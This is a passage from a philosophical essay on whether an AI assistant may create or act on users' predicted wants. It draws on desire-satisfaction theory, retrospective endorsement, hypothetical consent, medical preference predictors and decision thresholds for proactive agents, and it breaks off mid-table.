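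On the *desire-satisfaction theory*, a person's life goes better to the extent that she gets what she wants. This suits an assistant, which can judge what is good for a user by what she wants. A desire is satisfied when the world is as she wants it, whether or not she knows. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) pointed out that the simplest version counts too many desires. If Parfit wants a sick stranger to recover, and the stranger recovers years later without his knowing, that version implies that Parfit's life has gone better. He thought it more plausible to count only desires about one's own life. On that view, a woman who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if somebody deceives her, even if she never finds out.

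The theory has the same problem as defining alignment by satisfied wants. We can make a person's desires match the world by changing either one, and the two seem equally good under the theory. If a user wants to join a choir that is full, an assistant could instead get her to want a pottery class that has places.

In *The Desire Machine*, the philosopher Paul Forrester imagines an extreme case in which minor brain surgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates her again, she has no reason to change anything, and she sinks into lethargy. All her desires are satisfied, yet Forrester thinks the operation would plainly be bad for her.

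### A drug that you would always want

In Parfit's own example, somebody injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't unpleasant unless you have to wait more than an hour, which you never will, because you have a supply for life. The dose gives you no pleasure either. You would only mildly prefer not to have become addicted, because the main drawback is having to carry the drug around.

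Suppose each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be addicted counts for 2 a day. Subtracting the frustrated desire from the satisfied ones leaves a gain of 8 a day, so by this count whoever injected you has done you a great favour. Parfit found this implausible. We could try to avoid it by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony wants the pain to stop and would also prefer not to have that desire, so this rule would imply that agony isn't bad for her.

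Parfit's solution was to count only *global* preferences, those about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction, so the injection makes your life worse. The pottery class passes this test if the user comes to like being someone who spends Thursdays at the wheel, because her new want is then part of a life she prefers. If she goes every week because of a nagging urge and wishes she had never started, the class has made her life worse, however often she satisfies the urge.

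In a 2020 commentary, the philosopher Chris Heathwood doubts that Parfit's drug example makes sense. He argues that someone who badly wants an injection, knows she is getting it and still wants it while it happens would surely enjoy it. Giving her the drug would then be like introducing a friend to a harmless food that she comes to crave and can have every day, and few people would say that a morning coffee habit ruins a person's life. Heathwood also asks why a weak wish about one's life as a whole should outweigh strong daily satisfactions. Someone with a strict religious upbringing may wish she didn't enjoy certain innocent pleasures, but she might still be better off enjoying them.

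But the comparison with coffee works only because people enjoy coffee. If the drug looks harmless once we add pleasure, the reason may be the pleasure rather than the satisfied desire. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being attracted to it, and argues that only attraction matters to well-being. A user who goes to the pottery class because it is in her calendar wants to go in the sense that she is disposed to, but that alone doesn't show that the class does her any good.

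### Does a new want add anything?

In 1998, the German philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed a more radical answer called *antifrustrationism*. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than not having the preference. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

Suppose the user enrols in a course of 40 pottery classes and has a want of strength 5 to attend each one. The studio holds 36 and cancels four. If satisfied wants add value and frustrated wants subtract it, the course is worth 36 × 5 − 4 × 5 = 160. Fehige counts only the frustrated wants, which makes it worth −4 × 5 = −20. Both totals would be zero if she had never heard of pottery, and Fehige's would also be zero if the studio held all 40 classes.

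On Fehige's view, the class could still do her good. She may already have wanted company, or an excuse to get out of the house, and the class could end the frustration of those wants. The refund also does her good, because she already wanted not to waste money. But the assistant does her no further good by giving her a want for pottery and then satisfying it.

Antifrustrationism handles the case of the addictive drug well. The daily injections do you no good, and your unmet wish not to be addicted counts against them. It also implies that an assistant can't make up for overriding a want by creating and satisfying new ones. If the user wanted to spend this Thursday at home, the assistant can't make up for her lost evening by giving her a want for clay and satisfying it.

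Fehige's view has serious drawbacks, however. A person who wanted nothing could never be frustrated, so Fehige has to deny that she would gain anything from acquiring some interests. Forrester, arguing against a different theory, takes it as obvious that she would. Critics also object that the view implies a wonderful life with a single unmet wish is worse than never being created.

An example from Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, helps isolate the disagreement. Steven is so depressed that he doesn't care about the weather, and he will spend the rest of his life in cold Fargo, North Dakota. Two drugs would each cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He should obviously take the one that makes him prefer the cold. Fehige can agree, because the other drug would leave him with a frustrated preference. A third drug would cure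 Steven and leave him indifferent to the weather. Fehige's view implies that this is exactly as good for him as coming to love the cold. That is hard to believe if we picture Steven delighted by the frost on a January morning, though we may be counting his delight and not the satisfied preference.

### Which wants should judge the result?

Even if new wants add value, we still have to decide whether to judge the pottery class by the wants the user has now or by those she would have after it. Designers of reward functions face the same choice. Heathwood's 2020 commentary describes someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine and sticks with food that barely excites her, though she would love the new cuisine if she tried it. Judged by her present wants, her usual dinner is better for her, which seems wrong.

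Parfit thought each option should be judged by the preferences a person would have if he chose it. Suppose he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would never regret either. His lack of regret about reading then doesn't show that reading was better. But if he would be mildly glad he had gone to the party and very glad he had stayed in to read, reading gives him a better evening. By the same rule, pottery is better for the user than staying at home if she would be more glad to have done it.

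This rule gives stranger results when applied to larger choices. In Heathwood's example of the Brand-New Life, a billionaire offers you a city, a career and a circle of friends that don't appeal to you at all. You would have to leave your present life for good, but a pill would gradually make you want the new one and stop missing the old. More of your desires would be satisfied than if you stayed. Heathwood, who defends the theory, accepts that you would be better off, but would refuse the offer anyway and doesn't think refusing has to be irrational.

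Dale Dorsey tried to block such results in *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). He discusses Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or take a pill that will make her prefer to remain a pilot. She would be equally satisfied either way, but Dorsey thinks she should take the tests. He holds that an act can't justify itself, so a preference she would have only because she took the pill can't be a reason to take it. If Dorsey is right, the user's future love of pottery can't count in favour of booking the class, because she would not have it without the booking.

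Heathwood replies with a more ordinary case than the pill. Suppose Faith would come to prefer remaining a pilot if she thought about it for longer. Dorsey's rule would make thinking longer a mistake. Riesen has to paint his house white or grey, prefers white, and would prefer grey after more thought. He will be happy with whichever he picks, and it is hard to believe that he has to stop thinking while he still prefers white. Steven will like the cold only if he takes the drug, which is clearly a reason to take it, so his case also counts against the rule.

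These examples show that someone can benefit from satisfying a want that an act created, but not that the assistant should create such wants. Steven will live in the cold whatever he does, so he gives up nothing to satisfy his new preference. Satisfying a want for pottery takes an evening a week, and also money once the free trial ends. People in Heathwood's other examples change their minds through their own reflection, which is not how weeks of potters' videos in a morning summary would change a user's mind.

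Forrester would keep the desire theory but give more weight to desires for things worth wanting. If a satisfied desire has strength *s* and its object is worth wanting to degree *f*, it contributes *f* × *s* to well-being. A person who leaves the desire machine wanting all the world's injustice gains little from getting it, because *f* is close to zero. Pottery should have a fairly high *f*. But *f* doesn't depend only on what the person wants, so somebody has to judge how worthwhile her hobbies are, and people often prefer the desire theory because it avoids such judgments.

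### The fully informed adviser

Peter Railton offered a way to correct a person's wants without appealing to anyone else's values. In 1986 he described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew everything about his body and his situation, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, a person's good consists in what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of herself would want her to want or pursue in her actual situation.

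On this theory, a want might matter before the user forms it. The adviser is an imagined version of the user who vividly knows what a year of pottery, and every alternative, would be like for her. If this adviser would want her to take up pottery, it is already good for her, and an assistant that forecasts the want correctly discovers that good rather than creating it. But the adviser could also advise against pottery, even though she would love it, because it would crowd out Thursday dinners with her sister.

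David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have the knowledge the adviser needs. Some lives can be known only by living them, and having lived one changes what another is like. A person who has seen the world can't experience what it is like to have known only a small Amish village. If the adviser samples each life and forgets it before starting the next, it isn't clear how she could compare them at the end. Hobbies raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since working with clay may feel different to someone who has already spent ten years as a printmaker.

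Connie Rosati added in 1995 that even if such an adviser were possible, the user might have no reason to listen to her. Someone who had absorbed thousands of lives would have a very different character, and her preferences might seem to the user like a stranger's. Railton's adviser recommends what suits the actual user rather than what she herself would enjoy. But she still decides based on her own concerns, which may have changed.

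In 2005, David Enoch asked why we should idealise wants. We check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch could never be wrong and there would be nothing to check. Similarly, if wanting things makes them good, it is unclear why informed wants should have more authority than actual ones. If we trust the adviser because she is better at recognising what is good for the user, then something other than wanting must make it good. Sobel later defended idealisation on the ground that people want things as they believe them to be, so information brings a want closer to its real object. That works well for Lonnie, who was mistaken about milk, but less well for the user, who has no want for pottery that could be mistaken.

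### Pleasure and things that are good anyway

Hedonists think pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. They would say the free class benefits the user if, counting the later effects of each, she enjoys it more than she would have enjoyed the evening at home. How she came to want it makes no difference in itself, so a paid campaign that she never discovers can do her as much good as a free class chosen for her sake. People who find this hard to accept usually point to Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which can simulate any experience a person wants. Most people think plugging into it would not be good for them, even though it would be extremely pleasant.

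*Objective-list* theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty, and that the bad things include being deceived or manipulated. Learning to throw a pot could therefore do the user some good even before she cares about it. The manipulation in the paid campaign would itself harm her, even if she never heard about the fee. On Parfit's version of the desire theory, the manipulation itself would harm her only if she wanted not to be manipulated.

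A list can explain why some strong wants don't seem worth satisfying. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. It is hard to believe that this life is best for him just because he wants it most. But a list gives an assistant a lot of latitude, since nearly every evening class develops some ability. Railton objected that something can't be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to her at all even when she was rational and fully informed. If the user learns to make excellent bowls but is bored throughout, most of us would doubt that the course did her much good.

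### She is glad now, so it was right

A developer might prefer to avoid these disputes and simply ask users afterwards. If the user turns out to love pottery, the developer could argue as follows:

1. If the assistant books the class, the user will later be glad that it did.
2. Her gladness will be reasonable and will not rest on false information.
3. If someone will reasonably be glad of what another did to her, it was right to treat her that way.
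4. So it was right to book the class.

This is an argument from *retrospective endorsement*, a person's approval of something after it has happened. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out that being glad in this sense means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which is more than feeling happy. So a user's happiness about pottery doesn't yet establish the first premise, because she may not have thought about what she would be doing instead.

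The second premise excludes cases such as a drug that makes people delighted with terrible decisions. It also counts against the paid campaign, because the user doesn't know why potters kept appearing in her morning summary.

The third premise fails even when the gladness is reasonable. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family who, on French television, blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted this gratitude, he would have had no right to break his son's legs.

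Harman's example is a fourteen-year-old girl wondering whether to have a baby. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably prefer that it exists, but she should still wait. Her later preference is reasonable because of an attachment she doesn't have yet. Harman thinks preferences differ from beliefs in this respect, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which makes a better-informed future belief a good guide to what to believe now, while preferences also depend on whom a person has come to love. The user may likewise make friends at the studio and be unable to wish she had never met them, although she would have had a better year in the choir.

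Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. If she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, knowing that she will be glad tomorrow to have worked is a good reason to think that she should. The progress on the paper justifies working, and her gladness is only a sign of that progress. A user who is glad she took up pottery because she sleeps better and has stopped dreading Thursdays is pointing to similar benefits, which she would have recognised as benefits before the class.

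### When the act creates the judge

A person's later approval of an act is most suspect when the act produced the values by which she approves of it. Howard discusses an example from Rawls in which a psychiatrist forces a patient to undergo a treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs. He says she will be glad of it, but the only reason he can give is that he will have treated her. Howard thinks Rawls was too quick to conclude that her approval is irrelevant, because all values have causes and she may have acquired good reasons of her own. A child who hated piano lessons can grow up to value music and explain why.

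Howard proposes considering a person's attitudes in every relevant future, not just the one the act brings about. The Fratellini boy would almost certainly have been glad to grow up with unbroken legs, and appalled to hear what his father had considered. The pottery booking does better on this test, because the user will probably have no serious complaint whether or not the assistant books the class. But her gladness gives the assistant little reason to choose pottery over another activity, because she might have been just as grateful for a choir. In experiments, people came to prefer faces they mistakenly believed they had chosen.

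L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns changes that people can't evaluate in advance. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about most. Having a child may be both. Somebody deciding whether to become a parent can't properly imagine the outcome and will have different values when she judges it. Paul suggests that she could instead decide whether she wants to discover who she would become. An assistant that books a pottery class by itself makes this decision for her, although one evening of pottery is unlikely to transform anyone and she can give it up the next week.

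Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, holds that people can imagine parenthood beforehand. Even if they couldn't, she argues, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. One worry is that parents may mistake their gladness that their children exist for evidence that having them was the better choice. Testimony from people at the pottery studio has a simpler fault, since it leaves out those who tried pottery and quit.

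In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values will change should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. For example, a user might now rate an evening at home at 5 and a pottery class at 3. If she never takes up pottery, she will still rate evenings at home at 5. If she does, she will come to rate pottery at 9. If her present and future selves get equal weight and her past selves get none, pottery scores 6 and staying at home scores 5. If her present self gets more than two thirds of the weight, staying at home scores higher. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights, which is reasonable when someone is deciding about her own life. But if an assistant chooses them, it can justify almost any class that she will come to like enough. The method also requires her present and future ratings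 to share a scale, and her later 9 may partly reflect a habit of rating everything higher.

### When later approval counts

The most useful check, which resembles Christman's test for autonomy, is to tell her how the want arose and see whether she still approves of it. If she learns about the fee and the weeks of videos but doesn't mind and still goes to the studio, her want for pottery doesn't depend on her ignorance of how it arose, and that is good evidence that pottery now belongs in her life.

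The user's gladness is much weaker evidence that the assistant acted well than that she benefited. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy about the money and still think the parent should never have taken the risk. So a survey should ask the user separately whether she is glad to do pottery and whether she thinks the assistant was right to get her into it that way. In the paid case she could easily answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and a single question about satisfaction would miss her objection.

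Her approval is also better evidence if it is stronger than it would have been for something else. A company could test this by randomly booking willing users into pottery, a choir or printmaking and asking them a year later how glad they are. If the three groups were equally glad, the result would show that people tend to like having a hobby, but it would lend little support to the claim that the assistant had known which hobby suited whom.

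### People who are trying to want something

Some people set out to acquire a new want. Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration* in her 2018 book of that name. A student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has something in it she can't yet hear. If she already loved it, she wouldn't need the class, and if she only wanted the grade, she would have no reason to keep listening afterwards. She knows that her present reasons are inadequate, and she expects to understand better ones as she learns. Callard calls her present reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value she doesn't fully grasp yet.

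On Callard's account, people usually come to value new things through a long effort of their own rather than in a single leap into the unknown. They may need a lot of help. The student's teacher decides what she should listen to, and a friend may drag her to a concert when she would rather stay in. Both are trying to give her a taste she doesn't have, but she has invited them to. She also has some idea of what she is aiming for, so she can notice if they are leading her toward something else.

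Suppose the user had told her assistant in January that she would like to become someone who makes things by hand, but always gives up after a week. The assistant then puts potters' videos in her morning summary, books a class and reminds her twice. Apart from the fee, this looks much like the paid campaign. Here, though, she asked for help in changing, and if she is glad a year later, she is judging the result partly by what she said she wanted in January. But "making things by hand" covers printmaking as well as pottery, and a studio's fee could still determine which of them she comes to love.

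Even a user who has asked for nothing might begin to aspire during the pottery class, if her bowl collapses and she goes home suspecting that the teacher can feel something in the clay that she can't. The assistant could then help with an effort that is her own. It would also have to let her stop, because people sometimes spend years trying to love opera and are happier once they admit that they don't.

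## Whether a correct prediction can stand in for consent

The user in the pottery case has agreed only to let her assistant make bookings. If she had asked it to help her become someone who makes things, she would have agreed to at least some of what followed. But suppose the assistant could somehow predict with certainty that she would say yes to the class if asked. It would then have her *hypothetical consent*, the consent a person would have given if asked, and asking her might seem like a waste of her time.

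In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the classic reason to doubt that a correct prediction can stand in for consent. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. For example, a woman who never signed a lease owes no rent, even if she would certainly have signed one.

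*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) explains why this objection is so persuasive. Giving consent means using a power, and a power has its effect only when somebody uses it. Hypothetical consent therefore seems as useless as hypothetical water is to a thirsty person. Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters.

### Deep commitments and having the say

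An unconscious woman arrives at a hospital and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent to give one, but most people think they may go ahead because she would agree if she were awake. One objection is that her hypothetical consent adds nothing. She would agree because she wants to live, and that desire seems enough to justify the transfusion by itself.

Enoch replies that the doctor doesn't need to know why the patient would agree. She might agree because she fears death, because of her family, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. Those reasons matter to her, but the transfusion is permissible in every case because she would agree to it.

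Enoch then adds two more unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion, a woman because she is a Christian Scientist and a man because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the woman is at least more troubling, because her faith is central to how she sees herself, whereas he may want to be rid of his fear. Enoch calls the value at stake *nonalienation*, which means living by one's own deep commitments.

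Autonomy can also mean having the final say, which Enoch calls *sovereignty*. In his example, a daughter worried about her father's health won't pass him the salt at dinner. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, and he may agree with her about the health risk. But if he insists and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, because how he seasons his dinner is up to him, whatever he would have decided under other conditions.

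Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy a concern for nonalienation but never a concern for sovereignty. For example, people ruled by a dictator would lack sovereignty even if he governed exactly as their deep commitments required.

### What this means for the refund and the class

Suppose the assistant sends the refund claim without waiting for the user's approval. If the prediction is right, the claim fits what she cares about, so nonalienation is not an obstacle. Sovereignty may still be one, because the claim goes to the shop in her name. Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. He would have a complaint even if you had correctly predicted that he would say yes.

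People don't insist on deciding everything themselves, though. Enoch also discusses a passenger asleep on a train at the last stop. Another passenger may gently touch her to wake her, since she would surely agree. Many users would probably see the refund as closer to waking the passenger than to the book, but a user whose friend owns the shop might not.

The pottery case is harder because "she would have said yes" leaves out the conditions under which she is asked. She might say no today but yes if she knew how much she would enjoy it, and then we are imagining someone who already has the want. For the woman in the hospital, we only have to imagine that she is awake.

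Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent also barely applies here, because it rests on commitments a person already has, and the user has none that taking the class would honour. A correct prediction can show at most that the class wouldn't go against who she is, and the same is true of many other things she could do on a Thursday.

An assistant might correctly predict that a user would say yes when she would only be giving in. Enoch considers a Christian Scientist who is sincerely committed to refusing transfusions but would ask for one if he were awake and facing death. Enoch isn't sure what the doctor should do if this man is unconscious. Similarly, a user who has promised herself to keep Thursdays free might accept the class in a weak moment, and an assistant trained on acceptances would count her as willing.

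In the paid case, the user might say yes to the class as it appears in her calendar but no if she knew about the studio's fee. Enoch's example of an unsafe bridge suggests using the second answer. We may stop a man from stepping onto the bridge, whatever he says in ignorance, because he would want us to if he knew its condition. By that standard, the assistant has to predict what the user would say after learning about the fee and the weeks of videos.

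### Predicting for patients who can't answer

Medicine has the most experience of acting on hypothetical consent. When adults can no longer decide about their treatment, a relative or other *surrogate* usually decides for them. In many countries the surrogate should use *substituted judgment*, choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Even a perfect prediction would answer only the factual question.

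Surrogates often misjudge what patients would want. The usual figure for their accuracy, about 68 per cent, comes from a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler. Even close relatives rarely do better, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). Many surrogates also find it distressing to be responsible for the decision.

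Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. Their plan was to survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and record details such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007.

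Several philosophers objected that such a prediction isn't based on the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed training a language model further on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and answers to questions about treatment (*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, 2024).

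In one example, a 26-year-old woman, S, is in a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey-based predictor might show that most young women of her background would not want doctors to continue tube feeding, while a personalised one based on her own writing might show that she would want them to continue.

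*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first working predictor based on machine learning, which used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict their wishes about treatment after a cardiac arrest. It did at least as well as the participants' relatives, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* Its average accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The predictor's developers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had argued in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that digital twins do not respect patients' autonomy.

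A program can be 70 per cent accurate without using any information about the individual. If 70 people in 100 want resuscitation, it can reach that figure by answering yes for everybody. The study also covered only one kind of decision and did not test a language model trained on a patient's own writing. Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype of such a model in April 2026.

They are encouraged by the success of interview-based digital twins. But twins have done much worse on unfamiliar questions, and few people have thought much about tube feeding.

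### Reasons the patient never had

Critics say that even the personalised predictor can't understand why a patient wants something. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to understand this either. If a daughter remembers her father saying he would refuse a ventilator, doctors can respect his wishes even if neither she nor they know his reasons. A language model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live in a state like that. The family could judge how much weight to give the email.

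This is a good reply when the patient did express a view. It is weaker when the model has only inferred one from what similar people chose, because their choices may reflect a history the patient would not want to repeat. For example, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes partly to historical mistrust. A model could therefore predict a patient's choice correctly while treating distrust of hospitals as a preference for intensive care.

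Patients may also care about how others reach the decision. Someone might want her husband to decide even if a program would predict her wishes better. But when researchers told patients that relatives often don't know what the patient wants, only 21.8 per cent still prioritized involving their family.

Many patients never formed a view, which makes them the closest medical parallel to the pottery user. Earp and colleagues accept that there may be no record of what a patient thought, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. But they answer that relatives face the same difficulty, and that a predictor only has to improve on current practice. In their 2024 paper, they suggest that a predictor could also estimate how certain the patient would have been.

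Researchers can't check a prediction against the wishes of somebody who can no longer express them, so they ask healthy people what they would want in imaginary situations and see whether the predictor gives the same answers. If those people form their preferences while answering, as the students did when asked about poetry, a predictor can score well by forecasting answers that didn't exist before the survey. Such a forecast may still be the best guide a hospital has, because someone has to decide whether to continue treatment. That reason for relying on a forecast doesn't apply to pottery, since nobody has to make a decision about it.

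### The user can be asked

The case for the predictor depends on the patient being unable to answer. On Enoch's view, sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once a patient is unconscious, because she can't make the decision herself. The assistant's user is awake and can answer a message in a few seconds. If the assistant is certain that she will say yes, it has little to lose by asking, so its certainty is a weak reason to act without asking her.

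Some critics of the personalised predictor want to use it while patients can still speak. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that it could draft a person's instructions for future treatment, which she would then correct and approve. This would save her effort and still leave the decision to her.

The user's answer may depend on how the assistant words the question, but she can consent to something she didn't already want. If nobody chose the wording to get her to say yes, she has still made the decision, even if she made up her mind on the spot. Walker (2020) argues in *Value of choice* that the opportunity to decide can also be valuable apart from the act of deciding.

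Sometimes an assistant's user is more like the patient. Suppose the deadline for the refund is midnight and she is on a long flight without internet access. Waiting would cost her $300, and she would almost certainly want the claim sent. Hypothetical consent is a reasonable basis for sending it. A free trial class is rarely that urgent, and if she misses one, she loses nothing she has ever wanted.

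### Does the chooser know best?

So far the argument for asking has been that the decision belongs to the user. John Stuart Mill gave a different reason in *On Liberty* (1859), which is that people usually know their own circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong or may not fit a particular person. Hayek similarly argued that much of the knowledge useful in an economy concerns particular times and places, and that no central planner has it.

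If the reason to let people choose for themselves is that they know best, that reason weakens when something else could choose better for them. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) considers "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people choose and that governments might authorise or require. They could supply missing information and correct for biases that lead people to make choices that hurt them later. For example, someone who looks only at the price of a car may spend more on fuel for years. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants the engines to adapt to each person and leave her free to choose otherwise. He also warns that self-interested companies could use the engines to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards.

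This argument is much stronger for cars than for pottery. The engine can add up fuel costs, and nearly every buyer would rather not waste money. But a user's reluctance to go out on a Thursday could be a bias that keeps her from trying pottery, which she would love, or a preference for staying in. More data about her evenings may not settle which.

In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord objects to Sunstein's choice engines, which steer people towards what they would choose if they had adequate information and no biases. He asks who decides what counts as a bias. If the engine does, it sets the standard by which it judges a user's choices. Her preferences may also move towards the engine's picture of her as she follows its advice.

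McCord also thinks Sunstein uses only half of Mill's argument. Mill held that people develop judgement by making choices, and that their mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". A woman who accepts an engine's choice of car may get a better car but no practice in weighing what matters to her. As with the twelve bookings in a year, the worry is about the habit rather than any single choice.

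As evidence, McCord cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work but 17 per cent lower on exams they took without it. The study shows that people can learn less when a program does the work, but not that they lose the ability to tell what they want, which is a different skill from solving exam problems. Mill's argument also doesn't require people to make every choice themselves.

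### Would people let a shop choose for them?

In 2014, Sunstein surveyed about 500 Americans on *predictive shopping*, in which a company sends people goods and charges them before they have chosen anything. In one question, a bookseller sends only books it knows the customer would buy. In another, a monitor in the home orders goods such as soap and toilet paper when they run out. Customers can return anything for a refund or leave the programme.

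| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Books, if the customer signs up | 41% | 59% |
| Books, if the seller enrols customers without asking | 29% | 71% |
| Household goods, if the customer signs up | 38% | 62% |
| Household goods, if ordering starts without the customer's consent | 31% | 69% |

The question about books comes close to testing whether a correct prediction is enough, because the seller is assumed to be right. Most people still said no, though some may not have believed that a shop could predict so accurately, or may have wanted to enjoy browsing. Support was 12 points lower when the seller didn't ask first, which suggests that consent matters to some people even when they can send the books back. But the wording also changed, from whether people would join to whether they would approve, and the margin of error was 4.5 points. The smaller difference for household goods, 7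 points, is weaker evidence.

Sunstein also asked similar questions of a smaller, informal group of university students. Most rejected predictive shopping for books, but 69 per cent approved of automatic orders for household goods, even without consent. People who run out of soap already want more soap, so an automatic order serves a want they have. A book can introduce them to a subject they have never thought about, and many may prefer to come across it themselves.

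The critics disagreed about whether Sunstein had gone too far. Dayton Daily News' *Thoughts on predictive shopping?* reported that Evan Selinger, writing in *Forbes*, defended even the shopping list as worth keeping, though it is mundane and a hassle. Ryan Doerfler thought Sunstein was too cautious. Sunstein had accepted that people should choose for themselves where they benefit from variety, because a program that relies on past choices gives them more of the same. In New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, Doerfler answered that designers could build some variety into the program. An assistant designed that way might well suggest pottery to someone who has never shown an interest in it, which would broaden what she encounters without giving her any more of a say.

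In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) points out that people sometimes want others to choose for them, because they are busy or don't trust their own judgement. Forcing them to choose anyway can itself be paternalistic. The 41 per cent who would join the book programme would be giving actual consent without knowing which books were coming. A user who tells her assistant to surprise her on Thursdays has likewise consented to its choosing for her, so she has little reason to complain that it didn't ask about the pottery.

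The user in the pottery case said only that her assistant could make bookings. She may have meant dentists and restaurants, or anything that fits in her calendar. Whether she agreed to the class depends on what she understood when she gave that permission, and we can't learn that by predicting how much she will enjoy the class.

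## When to wait, ask, suggest or act

When a user lets her assistant make bookings, it still has to decide what to do about pottery. It could stay silent, or ask an open question, such as what she would like to do more of. It could suggest the Thursday class and wait for her answer, or book the class and tell her afterwards. Engineers have long made this kind of choice by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Their standard rule works well for the refund but doesn't work for pottery.

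### The standard rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped with scheduling. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to open her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or filled in an appointment for her to correct.

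Let *p* be the probability that she has the goal. If she has it, acting leaves her better off by *b* than doing nothing, and if she doesn't, acting leaves her worse off by *c*. Acting is better when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). Asking usually helps less than acting correctly but does less harm than acting wrongly. This gives two thresholds for *p*, and the program should stay silent below the lower one, ask between them and act above the higher one. LookOut's users could set both thresholds. The thresholds should be higher when she is concentrating and would be interrupted, and can be lower when she is in a hurry and would miss the help more.

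Horvitz later helped design Gumbo, which uses a version of this rule. In *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026), Tao An restates the rule for always-on assistants, saying they should intervene only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm of interrupting.

To apply the rule to the refund, suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the user would want the claim sent. If she would, sending it is worth $300 to her. If she wouldn't, perhaps because a friend owns the shop, the embarrassment is as bad for her as losing $400. Reading and approving a suggestion takes $2 worth of her attention. An open question takes $1 worth and has a one in ten chance of leading to a claim she wants.

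Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that she would love the pottery class, which would make it worth $100 to her. Otherwise she wastes an evening worth $20, so going is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = $16 on average. She would accept a suggestion 40 per cent of the time, but would go to 80 per cent of classes the assistant had already booked, because cancelling is a nuisance. The suggestion costs her $1 in attention and the surprise booking $5 in annoyance. An open question costs $1 and has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an activity worth $100.

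| Option | Refund | Pottery |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $0 | $0 |
| Ask an open question | $29.00 | $4.00 |
| Suggest it and wait | $283.00 | $5.40 |
| Do it and report | $265.00 | $7.80 |

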